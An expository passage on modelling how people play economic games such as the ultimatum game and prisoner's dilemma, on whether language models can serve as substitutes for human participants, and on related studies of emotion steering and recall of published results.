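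*h*(*a*) × exp(λ × *u*(*a*))

where *h*(*a*) is how often people would choose that move, *u*(*a*) is its expected payoff, and λ controls how much payoffs matter. At λ = 0 the program imitates people, and as λ grows it moves towards its best reply. If *h* is the same for every move, this is the logit rule. In the game of X and Y with a $5 prize, X earns $3.80 on average with people and Y earns $1.20, so with λ = 1 the program chooses X 98 percent of the time.

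Meta's Cicero used this kind of planning in 2022, along with a language model that negotiated in writing. In 40 anonymous online games of Diplomacy, it ranked in the top 10 percent of players who had played more than one game. The method depends on good records of how people play, and it can copy their bad habits along with the useful ones.

### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose an AI system will bargain for a person who has just refused 2 units out of 10. If the system assumes that people care only about money and sometimes make mistakes, it should treat the refusal as a mistake and accept the next offer of 2. The logit rule gives such a mistake a 27 percent chance at a precision of 0.5. In a fairness model, the person dislikes getting less than the other player, with an α above 1/3, and would want the system to refuse 2 again. In the frustration model, the person expected more than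 2. If they expected 5, their sensitivity to anger, θ, is above 1/12. What they want next time depends on what they expect by then.

All three models fit the refusal, but they predict different behaviour when the situation changes.

| Next time, the person is offered 2 and | Money and mistakes | Fairness | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| had expected 2 | Same chance of a slip | Refuses | Accepts |
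| waits before answering | Same chance, or fewer slips | Refuses | More likely to accept |
| a machine made the offer and a person gets the rest | Same chance of a slip | Refuses | Depends on whom they blame |
| a machine made the offer and nobody gets the rest | Same chance of a slip | Accepts | Accepts |

A system can use these differences to infer which explanation fits a player. Suppose it starts by treating the three explanations as equally likely. People who dislike inequality refuse an offer of 2 in 95 percent of cases. Frustrated people also refuse it in 95 percent of cases if they expected 5, but in only 5 percent if they expected 2. People in the third group refuse it by mistake in 27 percent of cases. After one refusal by someone who expected 5, the fairness and frustration explanations each have a probability of 44 percent, and mistakes have 12 percent. If the person then learns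 that most offers are about 2 and refuses again, the probability of the fairness explanation rises to 88 percent. If they accept, the probability of the frustration explanation rises to 79 percent.

Vavra and colleagues found two kinds of responder in one experiment. Some changed their answers with their expectations, and others behaved as if they disliked inequality. An AI system that used a single model for everyone would therefore be wrong about many of them. The system would also have to know what each person expected, which it can't infer from payoffs alone.

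### Behaviour alone does not reveal values

The calculation works because it considers only three explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a system could learn without such a restriction. They treat a person as a combination of a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. A system sees only the resulting behaviour, and any reward function could produce any behaviour if paired with the right planner.

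Someone who always refuses 2 and always accepts 5 may want to refuse unfair offers and be good at getting what they want. They may want the exact opposite and always choose the worst available action. Or they may want nothing and follow a fixed rule. Watching them after a delay, or with a machine, can't distinguish these explanations, because each can account for their behaviour in every situation they might face. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows the person's behaviour perfectly, so more data wouldn't help.

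When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work for inferring what people want. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a person's wants and the planner that turns those wants into actions. A realistic account has to list the person's biases as well as their wants, which takes a long program. An account in which the person wants nothing needs little more than a description of their behaviour. Reversing both the wants and the planner in the realistic account adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity can't rule out the opposite values either. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, and nobody has settled what counts as one.

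Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an AI system needs some built-in assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong, because it can't derive these assumptions from behaviour. People share such assumptions, which is why hardly anyone would believe that a person who refuses stingy offers secretly loves getting them. One such assumption, built into the logit model, is that people choose what they want more often than what they don't. If money is all they want, that assumption fails for the many responders who refuse 2 out of 10 most of the time.

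The choice of assumption matters most for anger. In Grimm and Mengel's experiment, responders mostly refused low offers straight away but mostly accepted them after about ten minutes. A system that relies on the later answer treats anger as a distortion, while one that relies on the first answer treats the refusal as something the person wanted until the anger passed. Both systems would predict the same choices but act differently on the person's behalf. Asking the person which answer they stand by would help, but only if the system assumes that people know what they want and will say so.

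### How people treat AI players

Most data for modelling human players come from people playing with other people, or with partners they believed were people. People may play differently when they know that the other player is an AI system. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, tested this with 72 students in the beauty-contest game. Each student tried to choose two thirds of the average of three players' numbers, with £3 at stake, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude.

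The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the language models. The share who chose 0, the Nash equilibrium, rose from 4 percent against people to 15 percent against the models. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, 6 said that the models could reason their way to it. Another 4 expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would choose 0 and share the prize. This is surprising, since the total prize is the same whatever the players do.

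ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50. Any lower number wins against two players who choose 50, so the students who expected the models to reason perfectly were wrong but won anyway. Both models are now very old, and people who have used stronger ones may have different expectations.

The order of play could also explain part of the difference, because every student faced people first and may have understood the game better by the time they faced the models. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the one session in which students played the comparable game against people before any other game, the gap in average choices shrank from 6 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant. Students still chose zero about three times as often against the models (17 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent), but this difference was only marginally significant.

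Expecting an AI player to reason well doesn't make people generous towards it. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Dvorak and colleagues in which responders demanded more when a language model made the offer. In another study, by Borthakur and colleagues, people were more likely to refuse a poor offer from an AI system than from a person, and reported more unpleasant feelings about it. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people excuse a machine because it can't mean to insult them.

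Niszczota and Antoniou tested whether people apply different social norms to machines. In two experiments with 2,658 people in Britain and the United States, they paid participants for correctly guessing how most others would rate an action. People judged a language model's split of the money less appropriate than the same split by a person. They also thought it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than one from a person. But they thought it no less appropriate for a machine to reject a person's offer than for another person to do so.

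The machines in these experiments acted for a human who had handed over the decision, so a responder may blame that person for hiding behind the machine as well as for the low offer. This matters because, in the frustration model, anger at a machine's offer can depend on whether someone else seems responsible. An experiment in which nobody collects the computer's share may therefore be a poor guide to how people will treat an AI system that bargains for its owner.

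People also offer less to AI players. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), human proposers who faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI made average opening offers of 3.33 points to the human and 2.39 to the AI. AI proposers made a similar distinction, offering 3.23 and 2.58. The gap showed little sign of changing over ten rounds. An AI bargainer that used people's opening offers to each other to predict their opening offers to it would overestimate them by about 40 percent.

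## Can language models stand in for human players?

Researchers in economics and psychology also use language models as replacement participants. They describe a game to the model, ask what it would do, and analyse the answers as if volunteers had given them. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) cites the low cost and the ability to run experiments that would be infeasible or unethical with people. For instance, researchers can offer a simulated responder a tenth of a year's income at almost no cost.

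A model that gets the average offer right is enough for someone who only wants to know that average, but most uses require more. In the minimum-effort game, for example, effort falls because somebody in the group starts low, and a group of copies of a model that always chose close to the average would have no low choice to follow. A model used to test explanations must also change its choices under the same conditions that change people's. It should refuse unfair offers less often after a wait or when refusing can't hurt the proposer, and more often when people would have expected a better offer.

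### The typical answer and the spread

In 2024, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues ran what they called a Turing test, using games such as the dictator and ultimatum games. They picked one chatbot answer and one human answer at random and checked which was more common among people. On average across the games, the chatbot's answer was more common.

Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, explain why this score can mislead. Suppose 50 percent of people offer 50 out of 100, 30 percent offer 40 and 20 percent offer 20. A model that always offers 50 gives a more common answer than the person it is compared with 50 percent of the time. A randomly chosen person compared with another does so only 31 percent of the time. The model scores higher because it never makes the less common offers that half of people make. A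 measure of the whole distribution would show this difference, since the model's offers would have to move by 9 points on average to match the human ones.

Saxena and colleagues applied both kinds of measure to eight language models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models, and to ten decision models. A decision model takes a description of a situation and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Across seven roles in five games, including both roles in the ultimatum game, the language models were better at giving the most common human answer, but the four strongest decision models came closer to the spread of human answers in 79 of 80 comparisons.

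A wide spread in a network's predicted probabilities doesn't prove that it has captured how people differ, because the spread may only reflect uncertainty about what people do. A field experiment on job offers is a better check. As the wage gap between two jobs changed, people's choices shifted gradually from one to the other. The strongest decision models reproduced that gradual shift, whereas the language models switched abruptly.

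Another way to get variety is to give each copy of a model a different character. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, told six models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, to be greedy, fair or selfless in an ultimatum game that allowed up to five rounds of offers. Two fair agents always reached a deal. Greedy and selfless agents nearly always chose a strategy that suited their character, but the splits were less extreme than the researchers expected, perhaps because companies train these models to please people. The researchers set the expected ranges themselves, such as a greedy proposer keeping at least 70 percent, so the study doesn't compare the agents with actual greedy people.

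### Repeated games and coordination

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Pedro Dal Bó had run with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They told each model that it was one of those students. Some players knew the number of rounds in advance. For others, a random draw after each round decided whether the game went on. The table shows how often players cooperated.

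| Chance of another round | People | Average of six models | Claude 3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one round announced) | 10% | 16% | 38% | 0% |
| None (chance given as zero) | 9% | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 in 2 | 27% | 38% | 100% | 2% |
| 3 in 4 | 38% | 38% | 99% | 1% |

In the bottom row, the models' average almost exactly matches people's, but only because some models nearly always cooperated and others nearly always defected. People cooperated four times as often when the chance of another round rose from zero to 3 in 4, while the models' average hardly changed. The first two rows are for the same game, described in different words. People played both versions alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when the instructions mentioned a chance of continuing, even though that chance was zero.

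Results from other repeated games show how quickly such comparisons go out of date. In rock-paper-scissors, a simple program that tended to repeat its move after losing beat the same six models by an average of 6.4 wins over 50 rounds, while people beat the program by the same margin. The newer models that Wang and colleagues tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, won more often than people against a different set of predictable programs.

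In coordination games, models have tended to do worse than people. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, cites a 2025 study by Elif Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, but poorly when two players had to match and each preferred a different match. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that prompting the model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own can help. The prompt also made human partners more likely to think they were playing with a person. This makes GPT-4 a better partner, but a doubtful stand-in for people, who don't receive such a prompt.

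### Asking a model how it feels

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of emotion, compared 4,068 agents built from four language models with 1,159 adults. In its game, one player divides 30 points with another, and an observer with 10 points may pay between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to nothing. The observer has lost nothing and can't gain by paying, so subgame-perfect equilibrium predicts no punishment if players care only about money.

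Observers rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, each from −100 to 100, after seeing the split and again after deciding. All four models' ratings of unfair splits were 19 to 48 points more unpleasant than people's, and all four models punished more.

People punished more as the split became more unequal, and less as punishing became more expensive. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the split changed from 15:15 to 16:14, and then stayed high. Cost affected them less, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when it was more expensive. The correlation between the pleasantness of people's feelings and punishment was −0.19. For o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, it was −0.73, so o3-mini tended to punish more when it reported more unpleasant feelings.

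These are correlations, so Liu and colleagues also ran the game without asking about feelings. People and models both punished less, and the question made a bigger difference to three of the models than to people. They also had people solve a maths problem on the same kind of grid. People punished slightly less after the maths than after rating their feelings, so using the grid didn't cause the increase in punishment.

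Liu and colleagues call this causal evidence that emotion guides models' moral decisions, but what they varied was whether the model had to write down a feeling. A language model chooses words that follow from the text so far, and punishing follows more naturally than accepting after a report of −70. Being asked about feelings may also suggest to the model, as it may to people, that feelings ought to matter. With a model, unlike with a person, researchers could replace the report with a random number. If punishment followed that number, the written report would be causing it, whatever state had produced the original report.

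### Inducing emotion in a model

Two studies from 2026 tried to change the model's state directly. In one, *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) used priming and steering. Priming gives the model an emotional character or story in the prompt. Steering adds a fixed set of numbers, meant to represent an emotion, to the network's internal activity as it processes the game. The models then answered ultimatum offers that ranged from very to slightly unfair.

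Sadness and disgust made Qwen3, an open model with 4 billion parameters, reject more of the unfair offers. Priming tended to have extreme effects across the study's other tasks. After being primed with mild fear, for example, Qwen3 never gambled, whatever the odds. Steering had smaller and less reliable effects, but they looked more like human ones, because a model steered toward fear still took better gambles more often than worse ones.

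To illustrate the weakness of priming, the paper describes a model that calculates that a gamble is worth taking, then declines it because the user wants it to show fear. Such a model is following an instruction, so its choice is evidence only of what it has learned about how frightened people are supposed to act.

The match with people is also less impressive than it looks, because the mood experiments described earlier gave mixed results for both sadness and disgust. Qwen3 reproduced the clear-cut result that reviews usually cite, which is also the one most likely to have appeared in its training data.

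In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered 23 small models, most with fewer than 5 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal activity as it read short descriptions of events that had made people angry, happy, afraid and so on. They then found a direction in this activity that separated one emotion from the rest, and added it to the middle layers while the model played. To make the models less likely to recall textbook examples, they rewrote seven standard games as scenes from the board game Diplomacy, the video game StarCraft II and everyday jobs.

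They measured how far a choice moved as a share of the possible range, and how far it moved in the direction human studies suggest.

| Share of the possible range | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Qwen3 (4B) |
|---|---|---|
| Total movement, emotion added | 39% | 24% |
| Total movement, random direction added | 40% | 25% |
| Movement in the human direction, emotion added | 6% | 1% |
| Movement in the human direction, random direction added | 1% | 0.3% |

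These figures are averages over the games, from runs in which the models reasoned step by step. Adding a random direction changed choices as much as adding an emotion did, so most of the movement was a reaction to any disturbance. Only the small part in the human direction was specific to emotion. It was largest for ultimatum responders, reaching 38 percent of the range in one model, but no model exceeded 8 percent in the stag hunt.

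It's also unclear whether the steering produced the intended emotional state. When Lin and colleagues steered one layer of a Qwen2.5 model at a time and asked the model to name its emotion, anger became the leading answer for at most 29 of 88 layers, and fear for at most 7. The games involved steering many layers at once, which may have had a stronger effect.

### Reacting to another player's face

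de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, left the model's own state alone and showed it the other player's. Models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner with a computer-drawn face. A cooperative partner smiled after both had cooperated and looked regretful after exploiting the model. A competitive partner did the opposite. The models saw only the pictures, without captions.

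Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o don't reason at length before answering. In an analysis that included people from an earlier version of the experiment, cooperation averaged 55 percent with cooperative faces and 44 percent with competitive ones. The faces accounted for 1.5 percent of the variation in people's cooperation, 1.2 percent in Claude 3.5's and 11 percent in Gemini's. The partner's strategy accounted for 18 percent in people and 96 percent in Claude 3.5. People varied for many reasons unrelated to the experiment, while runs of the same model differed little from one another, so any influence on a model looks larger by this measure.

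The overall effect of the faces disappeared in the newer reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). These models cooperated 91 percent of the time with a generous partner and 18 percent with an exploitative one. Faces still had some effect on Gemini 3, and on what all three models expected the partner to do. The change may not be due to reasoning, though. De Melo and colleagues asked the reasoning models to explain every choice, which they hadn't done in the main runs with the older models, and the two generations also differ in size, training data and safety training.

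### Better players, worse stand-ins

Reasoning may improve a model's play while making it less like a person's. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, asked models to predict the outcomes of the 121 board games described earlier, most of which nobody had played before. The predictions of o1 and o3 were closer than GPT-4's both to people's answers and to the results of perfect play. GPT-5's predictions were closer to perfect play than o3's but further from people's answers. They accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the results of perfect play, compared with 71 percent for o3's predictions and 62 percent for people's. Instructions could make o3 more accurate, but it was harder to make GPT-5 answer like a novice.

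The same tendency appears in Zheng's experiment, where the two models built for reasoning, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, cooperated less than 10 percent of the time under every condition. Tak and colleagues also found that reasoning made Qwen3 choose gambles almost entirely by their average payoff, with little sign of the extra weight that people give to losses. In Saxena's games, a reasoning model would miss the spread among human players, since everyone who calculates correctly gets the same answer.

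Liu's punishment game is a partial exception, because the reasoning models were more sensitive to cost than the others, as people are. But the link between reported feelings and choices resembled the human one about as closely in DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, as in DeepSeek-R1 (a correlation of 0.63 against 0.62). GPT-3.5, the oldest model, was furthest from people at 0.31. More capable models imitate people better up to a point, and the board games suggest that the newest models have passed it.

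### Recall or resemblance?

A model may match people because its training data include papers and textbooks that report what people do in these games. Teo argues that in famous games, a model retrieves the theoretical solution and so doesn't deviate from it as people do when their reasoning is limited. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that only retrieved the solution would offer 1 out of 10 and always defect. Teo's survey of 15 comparisons finds that models split money more equally than people and usually cooperate more. Models may instead be retrieving the published human results, or they may act this way because their training rewards them for being agreeable.

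Zhang and Sarkar's *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) cites two recent studies that support the worry that models recall the solutions to famous games instead of working them out. In one, models did much worse on games with random payoffs than on a famous game. In the other, models kept playing the famous solution after the researchers changed the payoffs so that it was wrong.

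To get around this, Zhang and Sarkar built games in which each level of reasoning leads to a different choice. In one, you ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it, plus 24 if you asked for exactly 2 less than the other player. Someone who doesn't reason asks for 70, a level-1 player 68, a level-2 player 66, and so on. The researchers told the models how deeply their opponent reasoned, up to nine levels. Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro gave the right number in about 90 percent of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 49 percent, usually because it stopped one level short. So these models can work out an unfamiliar game. When the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past choices, they still did well in this game, but in a bargaining game they were right less than 3 percent of the time.

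Most people stop after one or two steps of strategic reasoning. A language model that can reason through ten steps imitates them poorly unless it can also predict where they stop, and researchers can test that only against human data that is new to the model.

| Test | If the model recalls published results | If it has learned how people behave |
|---|---|---|
| A new game, with human data collected for the purpose | The match with people weakens | The match holds |
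| A famous game with changed payoffs | Its choices stay the same | Its choices shift as people's do |
| An effect that textbooks report but careful experiments don't find | It shows the effect | It doesn't |
| The same game in different words | Its choices may change a lot | They change only as much as people's |

The new game could be a modified ultimatum game in which refusing an offer of 2 out of 10 costs the proposer only half of the 8, leaving them with 4. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, accepting is worth 2 − 6α and refusing −4α, so only people with an α above 1 would refuse. In their assumed population, refusals would fall from 70 percent to about 10 percent. Under the frustration formula, a responder who had expected 5 would refuse if θ were above 1/6, instead of 1/12 in the standard game. Researchers could run both games with people and with a model, then compare the refusal rates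 in the standard game and how far they fall in the modified one.

Researchers could also check whether one set of preferences explains a model's choices in several games, as Fehr and Schmidt proposed for people. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a suitable first step, in which a model answers offers from pools of 2 to 10 units, 100 times for each, and the researchers calculate α from the smallest share it accepts. If that α failed to predict the model's choices in other games, the model might be reproducing each game's published results separately.

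Each new game is also useful as a test only for a limited time, because later models can train on the human results once they are online. Researchers therefore have to keep some data private or continue inventing new games.
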